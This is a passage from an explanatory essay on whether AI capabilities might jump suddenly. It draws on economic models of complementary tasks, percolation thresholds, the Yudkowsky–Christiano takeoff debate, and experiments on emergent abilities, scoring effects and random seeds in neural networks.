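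In other cases, the slow component has little to do with intelligence. Duraisamy's examples include collecting samples from the ocean floor, building a $10 billion telescope and certifying an aircraft as safe. A sudden improvement in AI would not immediately speed these up much. The 2025 post *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* raises this kind of problem for a well-known scenario of very fast AI progress.

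### The O-ring model

When a mistake in any of several tasks can spoil a product, output rises steeply with skill. The economist Michael Kremer showed this with a model in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993), named after the rubber seal that failed on the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, causing it to break apart although most of its other parts were working. For example, in a job with 100 steps, a worker who gets 4% of steps wrong finishes only 1.7% of attempts without a mistake. Halving the error rate to 2% raises this to 13%, and halving it again to 1% raises it to 37%. An AI whose error rate falls steadily can therefore go from almost useless to fairly useful by the time that rate has halved twice.

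*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the O-ring model to jobs that machines take over task by task. The job's output depends on the quality of each task multiplied together, and a worker relieved of one task spends the time on the others. As a result, firms may automate several tasks at once even if the machines improve smoothly.

Suppose a firm's worker divides the day equally among four tasks and does each at quality 1. Output is the product of the four qualities, so it is also 1. Quality is proportional to the time spent. If a machine does one task at quality 1, the worker has a third of the day for each of the other three. Their quality rises to 4/3, and output rises to (4/3)³, or about 2.37. With two machines, the worker has half the day for each remaining task, and output is 2², or 4. The first machine therefore adds 1.37 and the second adds 1.63. If each costs 1.45,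 one machine loses money but two together make a small profit, so the firm should buy both or neither. If the machines' quality is only 0.98, two still cost slightly more than they add. At 0.99 they add slightly more than they cost, so the firm buys both and its output goes from 1 to 3.9.

In that case, a tiny improvement in the machines makes one firm's output jump. But firms have different costs and would switch at different times, so output across an industry would probably rise more smoothly. *Chaining tasks, redefining work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) also finds that productivity can respond unevenly to better AI. In their model, AI can carry out several neighbouring steps as an unbroken chain. One step that still needs a person can split a long chain in two, so automating that step can be worth more than the work saved on it.

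The O-ring model also supports a common reply to the argument for a jump, that people fill in for the skills machines lack. Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent* gives the example of a lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents and has more time for strategy. Much of the benefit of automation arrives while people still do the hardest part of the job. In the four-task example, output quadruples although machines do only half the tasks. A missing skill limits what a machine can do alone much more than it limits what the machine and a person produce together.

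Employment could still change abruptly. Imas points out in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that a firm gains most from automating the last task in a job, because it can then do without the worker. If a $10 million system automates one task of twenty, the firm still has to employ somebody for the other nineteen. A reader commenting on the piece suggests that firms may therefore invest little until only one task is left, and then replace people very quickly. On this account, workers become more valuable until firms suddenly no longer need them. Gans notes that firms redraw jobs as they automate, which could make the change less abrupt. A hospital with AI that reads scans might have one person discuss the results with other doctors and another monitor the AI. Each of those jobs can then change at its own pace.

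### Weak links in the whole economy

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, ask what happens if an entire economy consists of complementary tasks. They combine the outputs *Y*ᵢ of the tasks into total output *Y* with the formula

*Y* = (Σ *Y*ᵢ^((*σ*−1)/*σ*))^(*σ*/(*σ*−1)).

The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily one task can stand in for another. The formula approaches a simple sum as *σ* becomes very large, and total output approaches that of the scarcest task as *σ* approaches zero. Jones and Tonetti mostly use 0.3. At any value below 1, if every task but one has infinite output, total output is still finite and equals the output of the remaining task.

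They use this to calculate the effect of doing some tasks infinitely well while everything else stays the same. If those tasks now account for a share *s* of the economy, output grows by a factor of

(1 / (1 − *s*))^(*σ*/(1−*σ*)).

Software is about 2% of US output, so infinitely good software would add about 2% to the economy if *σ* were 0.5, and less if it were 0.3. Work that a person could do remotely on a computer makes up about a third of the economy, by their rough estimate. At *σ* = 0.3, doing all of that work infinitely well would add less than a fifth to output. Doing 95% of the economy's work infinitely well would multiply output by 3.6, doing 99% would multiply it by about 7, and the gain would become infinite only at 100%.

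This resembles the table for Amdahl's law, but Jones and Tonetti don't predict a sudden change when machines take over the last tasks. In their model, firms normally replace a worker with a machine when the two cost the same, so the switch adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes later because machines keep improving faster than people. The March 2026 version of their paper includes a scenario in which machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. In that scenario, growth exceeds 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes become infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people. If some do, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks.

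In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor thinks even the fast scenario is too slow. The post cites a figure of 13% growth by 2040 for that scenario and predicts at least 30%, mainly because it expects automation to come earlier. A more basic problem with using the model to predict jumps is that Jones and Tonetti assume the difficulty of automating tasks varies smoothly from one task to the next, and they fit this pattern to data from 1950 to 2023. The weak links in the model therefore disappear one after another. An AI that could suddenly do most of the remaining tasks would not fit this pattern, and a newly discovered general algorithm might produce such an AI.

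Yudkowsky accepts that the economy has weak links, but he expects them to stop mattering at about the same time rather than give way gradually, as they do in Jones and Tonetti. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), an exchange about Christiano's essay on takeoff, he asks what good it does to design a vaccine in an hour instead of a day when design is no longer what delays vaccines. He expects rules and bureaucracy to keep economic growth near its trend until an AI is capable enough to get around them all. Economic output would look similar in both cases until shortly before that point.

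Weak links also limit AI's benefits more than its harms. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that large economic gains require automating the vast majority of the links, but that breaking just one can do great damage. For example, an AI that was superhuman only at software engineering could help an attacker hack the financial system. The risks from a collection of skills could therefore rise sharply well before the economic benefits do.

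### Connectivity thresholds

A collection of skills can also change quickly without any one skill improving much, if the connections between the skills become denser. *Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a 1987 paper by Bernardo Huberman and Tad Hogg, applied the physics of sudden changes, such as water freezing, to large AI programs.

Luu (2017), in *Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence*, explains their simplest model. One process in a program sets off others, each of those sets off more, and so on. If each process sets off *z* others on average, there are *z*ᵘ processes after *u* steps. When *z* is below 1, the average total is

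1 + *z* + *z*² + … = 1 / (1 − *z*).

The total is 2 when *z* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. When *z* is 1 or above, the total has no limit.

The same mathematics describes a program that searches a tree of possibilities for one correct path. Suppose the tree has ten branches at every point and the program uses a rule of thumb to discard bad branches. If the rule wrongly keeps 11% of them, *z* is 1.1, and in a tree 100 levels deep the program examines about 680,000 points on average. If it wrongly keeps only 9%, *z* is 0.9, and the program examines about 460. In a tree ten levels deep, the same improvement reduces the number only from about 39 to about 24. Testing the better rule on small problems would therefore give a researcher little idea of what it could do on large ones.

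Connections between skills could have a similar threshold. Skills can be represented as points, with a line between any two that the AI can use together. Cheeseman, Kanefsky and Taylor describe how, if the lines are placed at random, the largest connected group grows very rapidly near a critical number of lines, which is reached when points have an average of one line each. In a very large collection, the largest group contains a negligible share of the points at an average of 0.9 lines, about 18% at 1.1 and about 58% at 1.5. An AI could become able to use most of its skills together in this way, without learning any new ones.

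Small systems change less sharply. Luu describes simulations from 1987 in which researchers repeatedly activated one point in a 100-point network and measured how far the activity spread. Activity began to spread widely near the predicted threshold, but the change was gradual. Even in an infinite random network, the largest group grows continuously from nothing, although quickly.

It is unclear how well this model describes AI. Developers connect skills deliberately, starting with the most useful combinations, and nobody has counted the connections between the skills of a modern AI system. Some experiments have studied percolation, the physicists' name for this kind of threshold, but they concern learning inside small neural networks. The model does show that a bundle of skills can improve rapidly without the addition of one missing skill.

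### Reflection as the last component

Yudkowsky usually argues for a simple core of intelligence, but in the 2021 exchange he described a jump that depends on a collection of separate abilities. He imagined somebody putting together the pieces of general intelligence. For humans, he listed perception with some control over imagination, a library of concepts, memory of events and memory for practised skills. He said that chimpanzees have all of these, and that adding some reflection produces a human. Reflection here roughly means a mind's ability to examine and direct its own thinking.

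His example then moves from biology to AI. Once developers have a working artificial brain, he wrote, they can make it 100 times larger with 100 times as many chips, and run some of its thoughts 10,000 times faster. It would then have more brainpower than the people who designed it and could design a smarter successor. In this example, reflection completes the bundle, but that alone would take AI only to about human level. Most of the gain beyond that comes from hardware and from AI that improves AI.

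Yudkowsky offered the list as an illustration and thought the real design might be simpler. Still, the example works equally well if perception, concepts and memory are unrelated mechanisms that researchers built separately. The jump depends on reflection coming last and making everything else much more useful. More generally, Yudkowsky argued that an AI with 19 of the 20 critical insights need not have 95% of the ability of an AI with all 20. He also thought AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, surprised the field by combining many pieces that each had precedents elsewhere.

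A recent development in AI looks a little like adding reflection last. Language models already had broad knowledge and fluent language when OpenAI began training them to reason at length and correct their own mistakes. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's o1 model was about 16 months ahead of the old trend. That was a real jump, but tiny compared with the difference between chimpanzees and humans. Yudkowsky might reasonably answer that o1 still lacked the kind of reflection he meant.

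Christiano objects to the order in which abilities arrive in the example. Evolution wasn't trying to make chimpanzees good at science or engineering, but AI developers are trying to make useful systems. If some ability makes all the others much more useful, developers should include a crude version as early as they can, even if that means giving up some speed or spending more money. Reflection would then improve alongside the other components instead of arriving last in finished form. People still disagree about how much the comparison with chimpanzees can tell us about AI.

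### The missing gear

*Missing gear for intelligence*, on Issa Rice's wiki, names the more general argument that a small final piece could make an almost complete AI suddenly work. Similarly, a car with nearly all its parts may not move if its gearbox is missing one gear. Unlike a "secret sauce", which is a major insight into intelligence, a missing gear could be minor and even rather boring. The team that found it first could still gain a huge lead.

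Yudkowsky has argued that removing a few simple gears that make up 2% of a machine's mass can reduce its performance by far more than 2%. His example was children who grow up without human contact. They have ordinary brains but lack the language and habits of thought that other people teach, and their abilities suffer badly.

Yudkowsky also noted a problem with applying the idea to human evolution. An engineer can build a machine that doesn't work until the last part is added, but evolution can't, because every ancestor had to survive with the brain it had. If a few late changes did greatly increase human intelligence, he thought the candidates included reflection and a change in motivation, such as greater curiosity. He would not expect a change in motivation to cause a jump in AI, presumably because developers could direct their systems at useful problems from the start.

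The wiki also cites the computer scientist Wei Dai, who noted that the mathematician John von Neumann was far more capable than a typical professor, though their brains must have had very similar architectures. Wei Dai speculated that a few design tweaks might therefore produce a comparable improvement in AI. However, the genetic part of the variation in people's test scores comes mostly from a very large number of variants with tiny effects. Von Neumann may have had an unusually good combination of thousands of them, which would make his ability poor evidence for a single missing gear.

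AI Impacts replies more generally that developers work hardest on whatever is holding them back. Suppose guns can fire bullets at 100 metres a second and would be a hundred times more useful at just over 500 than at just under. Manufacturers would be willing to spend almost a hundred times as much on a gun that reached 500. The speed of the best gun might then jump, but the new gun would also cost far more, so value for money need not jump. AI Impacts thinks nuclear weapons may fit this pattern, since they were a huge advance in explosive power per kilogram but not obviously per dollar.

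This reply works best when developers know what is missing. The wiki raises the question of whether AI Impacts assumes that developers can locate the threshold in advance. Gun makers can measure a bullet's speed and know how much more they need. An AI team may see only that its system fails at long projects, without knowing whether the cause is memory, planning or a bug in the training code. If the cause is a bug, the team may fix it cheaply in an afternoon, and both ability and value for money would jump. The missing-gear argument is therefore more plausible for unidentified faults than for weaknesses developers already know about.

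### Uneven skills

Even without a missing gear, AI might be far ahead of people in most respects by the time it can replace them. AI Impacts calls this the "uneven skills" argument. A self-driving car needs some minimum level of every driving skill before regulators allow it on the road. It may be much better than people at noticing bicycles long before it is good enough at everything else. When such cars become common, cyclists' safety could improve suddenly, even though bicycle detection had been improving for years.

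The argument applies to AGI almost by definition, because a system counts as AGI only once its weakest important skills are good enough. By then, most of its other skills should be superhuman, so the first AGI would be very uneven. Its arrival would look like a jump to anyone who had ignored AI until it could do a whole job.

AI Impacts finds this unconvincing for two reasons. First, a process that replaces another is likely to be better in some respects and only just adequate in others. Such replacements are common, but large jumps are rare. Second, people can use a machine's strengths before it can replace them. Drivers already navigate with the help of computers, so self-driving cars won't cause a sudden improvement in navigation. A car that detected bicycles well but steered badly could still warn a human driver.

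The missing skill may also be easier to divide than it looks. Driving safely, for example, is much harder in a crowded city than on a quiet motorway. As Imas notes, companies such as Aurora Innovation and Kodiak Robotics already run self-driving trucks on limited routes. They can add routes as the trucks improve, so safe driving in general need not arrive all at once.

AI Impacts makes an exception for speed. If a computer thinks quickly but can't drive safely, a human driver can't use its speed. Similarly, if an AI does office work in seconds but a person then has to check it, the work speeds up greatly only when the person stops checking.

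Even so, people can check less often before they stop checking altogether. Suppose an AI does an hour of human work in one minute, and each check takes a person ten minutes. Checking after every hour's worth of work makes the process about five times faster than a person working alone. Checking after every ten hours' worth makes it 30 times faster, and after every hundred, about 55 times faster. Removing checks entirely raises this only to 60 times. METR's time horizons suggest that, in software at least, the amount of work AI can do between checks has been growing gradually, though quickly. A jump in speed is more likely where people can't reduce checks gradually, for example where the law requires a person to sign off on every decision and then changes to drop that requirement.

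## Gradual and sudden gains of skill in trained models

Examples about laboratories and drivers can show that both sudden and gradual progress are possible. To find out when each occurs, researchers can experiment on neural networks, keeping the architecture the same and changing only the model's size, its data, the task or the way they score the answers.

### Emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) collects dozens of cases in which language models seemed to gain an ability suddenly as they grew. It calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. Scores stay near chance until the models reach a certain size, then climb well above it. For example, the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero at adding and subtracting three-digit numbers, but the version with 13 billion parameters did much better. On MMLU, a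 multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects such as history, law and mathematics, models trained with up to about 10²² calculations did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as much compute did substantially better.

In one of their cases, GPT-3 failed a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was at fault. They proposed training a model that reads text in both directions instead of only from left to right. Google's PaLM later beat chance on the test without that change, once it had 540 billion parameters, so a larger model was enough to overcome what had looked like a flaw in the architecture.

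Size was not the only factor, however. A version of PaLM with 62 billion parameters scored above chance on 14 tasks where two larger models had not, perhaps because it had better training data or a slightly different design.

The graphs also make these gains look more abrupt than they would if plotted against time. The largest GPT-3 used about 13 times as much compute as the 13-billion-parameter version, which is nearly two years of growth if compute grows fourfold a year. Between those two sizes, GPT-3 went from three-digit sums to sums with four and five digits. The longest sum it could do would therefore have grown fairly slowly, even though each length of number looks like a separate jump.

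### The "mirage" reply

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argued that many of the jumps come from how researchers score answers. Exact-match scoring gives an answer full marks if every word is right and none otherwise.

Suppose five models of increasing size attempt a task that requires a ten-word answer. Each model is ten percentage points more likely than the last to get any given word right, and mistakes on different words are independent.

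| Model | Chance that each word is right | Average number of wrong words | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| B | 60% | 4 | 0.6% |
| C | 70% | 3 | 2.8% |
| D | 80% | 2 | 10.7% |
| E | 90% | 1 | 34.9% |

Each model makes one fewer mistake than the one before, but the exact-match score rises by half a percentage point between A and B and by 24 points between D and E.

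A short test makes the change look even more sudden. On 100 questions, model A has about a 91% chance of getting none right, so it would probably seem to lack the ability. On 10,000 questions, it would get about ten right.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested both effects on GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with size. When they kept the all-or-nothing score but asked many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. They also found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores. They didn't establish how many of these jumps disappear under a graded score, because they could re-mark only the models whose answers were available, such as Google's LaMDA. LaMDA's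 jumps did disappear.

Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six BIG-Bench tasks, small models were becoming better at predicting the right answer while their official scores stayed flat. They thought this was an incomplete explanation, partly because it didn't help predict the model size at which the official score would rise.

All-or-nothing scores are often the right ones for practical purposes. A computer program with one wrong character may not run, and a bank transfer with one wrong digit goes to the wrong account. In such cases the sudden gain in usefulness is real, even if the underlying skill improved gradually. But the mirage argument shows that a developer with a graded score could have predicted the gain.

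A graded score can also be misleading. If the right answer to a sum is 21, counting wrong digits gives 22 and 11 the same mark, although 22 is much closer. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi et al., 2024) uses this example to argue that a smooth score is informative only if it reflects the structure of the task.

Some jumps also remain when researchers score performance differently. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models on MMLU and a similar Chinese exam, scoring them both by ordinary marks and by the probability they assigned to the right answer. All the scores stayed flat until the model's general prediction error fell below a certain level, and then improved. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work internally, concludes that the choice of score explains some reported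 jumps but not all. Researchers have also seen sharp changes in graded scores and in networks' internal representations during a single training run.

### Many small jumps and one smooth curve

Even if a network learns every skill abruptly, its overall performance can improve smoothly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues built a theory of scaling laws on this idea in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023). They suppose that what a model learns comes in indivisible pieces called quanta. A quantum might be a single fact or a small procedure, such as continuing a numbered list.

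Their model assumes that some skills are useful far more often than others, and that networks learn the most useful ones first. If we rank the skills by how often they are useful, the model gives the *k*th skill a frequency proportional to

*k*^(−(*α*+1)).

A network that has learned the first *n* skills then has a reducible error roughly proportional to

*n*^(−*α*).

The result is the smooth curve of a scaling law, even though the model learned each skill in one step. The steps are hard to see because the remaining skills are rare, so learning one more barely changes the average.

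Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on a simple network with 500 puzzles. In each puzzle, the network receives 100 ones and zeros and has to determine whether three particular positions contain an odd number of ones. The positions differ from puzzle to puzzle, so solving one doesn't help with another. With the frequencies they chose (*α* = 0.4), the most common puzzle made up about a third of the examples and the hundredth most common about one in 1,800. The network's error on a given puzzle typically stayed level for a while and then dropped. These drops came at different times, and the average error over all the puzzles fell smoothly.

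The network learned all 500 puzzles with a single learning algorithm, even though the puzzles are almost completely unrelated. The experiment therefore fits both the view that the network learns through one general mechanism and the view that what it learns is a bundle of separate skills.

Real language models show both sudden and gradual gains. Michaud and colleagues examined the Pythia models, a family of openly available transformers, on about ten million tokens of text. For some tokens, the prediction error dropped at one model size, but for most it fell over several sizes, as it would if many skills each helped a little. According to their theory, performance on a task should jump if the task depends on one skill, or on several that the model learns at about the same time. It should improve gradually if the model learns those skills at widely different times.

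The evidence that language models learn in indivisible pieces is fairly weak. Michaud and colleagues say this is probably their riskiest assumption, and they had only one model of each size, so some of the sudden drops in loss could be noise. To look for the pieces, they grouped 10,000 of a small model's predictions by the parameters they depended on, and many of the groups made sense. Group sizes fell off with an exponent of about 1.24, compared with the 1.08 the theory predicted, but the measurement was uncertain by at least 0.2.

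Other theories explain similar curves differently. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) suggests that networks learn many skills gradually and in parallel. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) considers a "domino" model, in which finishing one skill causes the network to start learning the next, and finds that it matches some published scaling laws better. A smooth overall curve is therefore poor evidence about whether individual skills were learned suddenly.

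### Skills that work only in combination

Michaud's puzzles don't depend on each other, but many tasks need several skills at once. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues studied this in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023), using an image generator that drew circles and triangles in two colours and two sizes. The training pictures included each shape, colour and size, but not every combination. For example, there were no small blue triangles.

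After about 20 passes through the data, the generator had learned combinations that differed from a training picture in one property. Small blue triangles, which differed in two, appeared quite suddenly at about the fortieth pass. Separate measurements of shape, size and colour showed that the generator could not reliably change the colour until late in training, so it could not draw a small blue triangle even after it had learned shape and size.

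An average of the three measurements rose smoothly throughout. Anyone using it as a graded score would have thought the generator was steadily learning to draw small blue triangles, when it could not yet draw them at all.

Okawa and colleagues also give a formula for how combined abilities develop. Suppose a task needs *n* basic abilities, and the model has a probability *p* of learning each missing one at every step of training. The chance that it has all of them after *t* steps is

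(1 − (1 − *p*)^*t*)^*n*.

If *p* is 5%, the model's chance of having a given ability rises from 10% to 90% between about step 2 and step 45. For a task that needs 100 abilities, the chance of having all of them makes the same rise between about step 74 and step 134. This second rise takes longer, 60 steps instead of 43, but it looks sudden because it follows a long period in which the model almost never succeeds.

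The generators were tiny, and Okawa and colleagues warn against applying the results directly to large models. They found a similar but less tidy pattern when they trained a generator on photographs of faces.

Lubana and colleagues went on to study several tasks at once. They invented a language with its own grammar and rules about which words belong together, much as a man can walk but a telephone can't. They trained a small GPT-style model to write sentences, unscramble sentences, and write sentences containing particular words.

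The model made both sudden and gradual progress in a single training run. It learned the grammar within about 100 steps. At about 1,000 steps, it suddenly learned which subjects, verbs and objects could go together. Soon afterwards it improved abruptly at unscrambling sentences and at writing them with given words, because both tasks depended on the rules it had just learned. It took much longer to learn which descriptions suited which things. Once that skill began to improve, it grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of training.

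Lubana and colleagues explain the start of this slower improvement with percolation, the rapid growth of a connected group as more links form. The model was trained on only a small fraction of the valid pairs of things and descriptions. But if it has learned that men and lawyers share some descriptions, it can predict that other descriptions of men also suit lawyers. Once it has been trained on enough pairs, most of the things and descriptions in a category form one connected group, and the model can fill in many of the missing pairs.

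The theory predicts that the training needed to reach this threshold grows with the square root of the number of descriptions, so four times as many descriptions should double it. The model's choice of descriptions did begin to improve at about the predicted times. But the same increase delayed the improvement in unscrambling about eightfold, and Lubana and colleagues could not explain why. Researchers can therefore predict some of these thresholds from theory if they know what structure the model has to learn, but in this experiment they had designed the structure themselves.

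### The role of chance

Most studies of emergent abilities train only one model of each size. A random seed determines a model's starting parameters and usually the order of its training data, so two models with the same design, size and data can learn different things.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, measured how much the random seed matters. They trained 200 small transformers of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the results fell into two clusters. Some models had learned a method that worked on longer numbers, and others failed almost completely. On a similar counting task, performance jumped abruptly as model size increased with one choice of seed, and improved steadily with another.

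Despite the jump in a typical run, the share of successful runs rose fairly smoothly as the models grew, and so did the average score of those runs. Suppose the chance of success is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% at five increasing model sizes. The average over many runs rises steadily, but a company that trains one model of each size sees only a success or a failure at each, and the size at which it first succeeds depends partly on luck. If two companies use the same recipe, there is a 9% chance that the first company succeeds at the second size and the other fails at the fourth.

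Zhao and colleagues also found a real threshold. Models with a single layer never learned to add longer numbers, however wide they were. When the models had enough layers, a cluster of successful runs appeared abruptly, but at a smaller size than the one at which most runs succeeded. Someone who trained one model of each size could easily have mistaken the larger size for the minimum needed.

The two clusters remained under a graded score, which is evidence against the view that such jumps always result from the scoring method. They also appeared in a larger language model, with about half a billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues made 80 copies of the model, randomly reset part of the final layers in each, and retrained them on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, nearly all the copies scored close to zero. At 10%, the copies split into a group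 near zero and a group that scored 25% or higher, where 25% is the score expected from guessing. At more than 20%, all 80 scored around or above the guessing level. A model three times as large consistently reached the guessing level with the 10% mixture.

These experiments used small models or partly reset ones, because training a leading model hundreds of times is too expensive. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) comes a little closer to ordinary practice and reports ten complete training runs of Pythia models at each of several sizes. On the simple task of continuing a repeated sequence, some of the smallest models never succeeded. All ten models at both 160 million and 410 million parameters succeeded, but at different points in training. Larger models learned the task earlier on average.

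Luck on one task may have little effect on general ability. In Zhao and colleagues' language-model experiment, the 80 copies' overall training errors formed a single smooth cluster, although their MMLU results fell into two groups. If chance affects each skill separately, a model that is unlucky with some skills will usually be lucky with others.

### Predicting performance on individual tasks

Performance often departs from a simple trend without jumping suddenly. Lourie and colleagues found performance predictable on 18 of 46 tasks (39%). On the other 28, performance jumped, got worse as models improved generally, went up and down, was too noisy to extrapolate, or showed no trend.

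Performance on a test of common-sense questions rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in another, which used different models and more answer choices. One study seemed to show no trend on a reading test because its models covered too narrow a range of general ability. Lourie and colleagues drew on only two research projects, and they think better methods may make more tasks predictable.

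Two papers from 2026 give some support to that hope. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* cites research in which accuracy often followed simple formulas based on compute when experimenters kept conditions constant. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* replaces fixed formulas with a network trained to predict how other models' scores will develop. Across 66 tasks, its accuracy predictions were off by about 2% on average, compared with 3.6% for a standard S-shaped formula. But a method with a low average error could still miss a rare jump.

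*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes a finding that models trained on the same data tend to have the same abilities when their prediction error is the same, even if their sizes and architectures differ. If so, what a model can do at a given level of error depends more on its data than on its architecture. However, *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites earlier work in which models with nearly identical errors differed substantially on particular tasks.

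Another approach is to look inside the network for signs that an ability is about to appear. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) tried this with induction, a language model's ability to continue a pattern it has seen earlier in the text. For example, a model that has read "Mrs Dalloway" once can predict "Dalloway" the next time it reads "Mrs". Researchers already knew that this ability depends on an earlier component, which keeps track of the token that precedes each one.

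Howe trained 30 small transformers with identical settings and different seeds. The order in which the models formed the earlier component almost exactly matched the order in which they acquired induction (a rank correlation of 0.977). The component typically formed about 15% of the training run before induction appeared. An ability that appears suddenly in a model's behaviour can therefore have a visible precursor inside the network.

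The precursor wasn't always reliable. Howe also designed a language in which the earlier component was useful even without induction, and prevented ten models from learning induction. The component still formed in all ten, so each was a false alarm. A stricter test that also checked for the next part of the mechanism gave no false alarms. This kind of forecast requires a detailed understanding of how an ability works, which researchers lack for most of what large models do.

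### When many tasks share a bottleneck

A jump on one task barely moves an average over 1,000 tasks. If each task's score went from 0% to 100% in a single day, and the jumps were spread evenly over ten years, about two tasks would jump each week. The average would rise almost steadily, by ten percentage points a year.

Now suppose that 300 of the tasks depend on the same missing skill, and the other 700 are spread out as before. The average rises by seven points a year until a model learns the missing skill, and then by 30 points at once, which is equal to more than four years of progress. If only ten tasks shared the missing skill, the jump would be one point, or about five weeks of progress. The size of the jump depends on how many tasks require the missing skill and how ready the models are to do those tasks once they learn it.

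Lubana and colleagues' language is a small example of a shared bottleneck, since two tasks improved at the same time when the model learned which words could be combined. MMLU is a more realistic example. Scores in many subjects rise at the same model size, which is odd because learning law doesn't teach a model physics. Zhao and colleagues attribute the abrupt rise to the multiple-choice answer format that all the subjects share. A model that hasn't learned the format can fail every subject, however much it knows. This could also explain why MMLU scores stay flat and then rise even when researchers use a graded score.

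Once a model learns the test's format, its scores can rise in 57 subjects at once, but only as far as its existing knowledge allows, and that knowledge may have been growing gradually for a long time. The rise may also make little difference to what people can do with the model, because they could already have asked it questions in another form.

A broader candidate is in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) discusses work by Lu and colleagues, who concluded that supposedly emergent abilities come from a combination of in-context learning, memory and knowledge of language. But most of the tasks in Wei and colleagues' list that models performed from examples in the prompt must have required something else as well. If in-context learning were the only bottleneck, performance on all of these tasks should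 have jumped at about the same point. Instead, their thresholds range from about 7 billion to 540 billion parameters. The training compute for those models differs by a factor of nearly 200, which is almost four years of growth at fourfold a year.

Models' limited ability to reason at length may have held back both their mathematics and their programming, which would help explain o1's lead over the older trend. The argument that one general algorithm would cause a jump requires a much broader bottleneck, in which the lack of that algorithm holds back nearly every kind of intellectual work. It also requires models to become good at most of that work soon after researchers supply the algorithm.

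None of these experiments could have revealed such a bottleneck, because each network had its complete learning algorithm from the first step of training. They do show that a fixed architecture does not determine whether a skill improves suddenly or gradually. In these experiments, that depended on the task, the score, chance and the other skills that the task required.

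## The missing premises, and whether the algorithm would be found in few steps

The argument from one general algorithm to a jump in AI ability needs four premises:

1. General intelligence rests mainly on one general algorithm.
2. That algorithm is still missing, and researchers will find it in one or a few steps.
3. Incomplete or inefficient versions of it are of little use, alone or combined with existing AI.
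4. Little research, compute or time separates the first useful version from superhuman ability.

If all four are true, AI ability will stay near its old trend until researchers complete the algorithm, and will then rise far above that trend in nearly every kind of intellectual work at about the same time.

Premise 1 describes how intelligence works, and it could be true no matter how or when the algorithm is discovered. If Premise 2 is false because researchers already have the algorithm, no discovery remains to cause a jump. If Premise 3 is false, people will use early versions as soon as they have them, and each version will raise the trend a little before the complete one arrives. If Premise 4 is false, the first useful version may be no better than an ordinary worker and may need years of research to improve much.

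Premises 2 to 4 lead to a jump even without Premise 1 if "algorithm" in them is replaced with "last component". In Yudkowsky's example, a mind has separate parts and lacks only reflection. AI ability would still jump if somebody supplied reflection in one step, half-finished reflection was of little use, and the completed system was only a little research away from superhuman ability. A unified architecture is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for a jump.

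Premises 2 and 3 partly overlap. If researchers find the whole algorithm in a single step, no incomplete versions exist, and Premise 3 can fail only because of versions that work but need too much compute. If incomplete versions are worthless, the number of steps hardly matters, because even if researchers need twenty discoveries, the whole gain comes with the twentieth. The number of steps matters most when each discovery helps somewhat.

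### An example with made-up probabilities

Premise 1 can still be evidence for a jump, because it may make the other premises more likely. The probabilities in this table are made up to show the arithmetic and are not estimates. Each one assumes that the premises in the rows above it are true.

| | If the architecture is unified | If it is a bundle of skills |
|---|---|---|
| One crucial piece is missing, and researchers find it in one or a few steps | 40% | 10% |
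| Partial versions of it are of little use | 50% | 50% |
| Little separates the first useful version from superhuman ability | 50% | 40% |
| All three, and therefore a jump | 10% | 2% |

With these numbers, a jump is five times as likely under a unified architecture as under a bundle, but its chance is still only 10%. Someone who thinks the two architectures equally likely should put the chance of a jump at 6%. Proving that intelligence is unified would raise this to 10%, and also proving that the algorithm is missing and only a few steps away would raise it to 25%.

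The inference is stronger in reverse. If a jump happened in this example, the same person should become 83% confident that intelligence is unified, because most of the chance of a jump came from that possibility.

Two people can also agree about the architecture and disagree about the jump. If both are certain that intelligence is unified, but one gives each of the other three premises a 90% chance and the other gives each 20%, the first puts the chance of a jump at 73% and the second at less than 1%. The example leaves out other routes to a jump, which would raise both probabilities.

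### Whether researchers already have the algorithm

If researchers already have the algorithm, they mostly need to build enough hardware to run it, which people would normally expect to happen gradually. AI Impacts says that today's deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) might already be the algorithm and need only more hardware and some adjustment.

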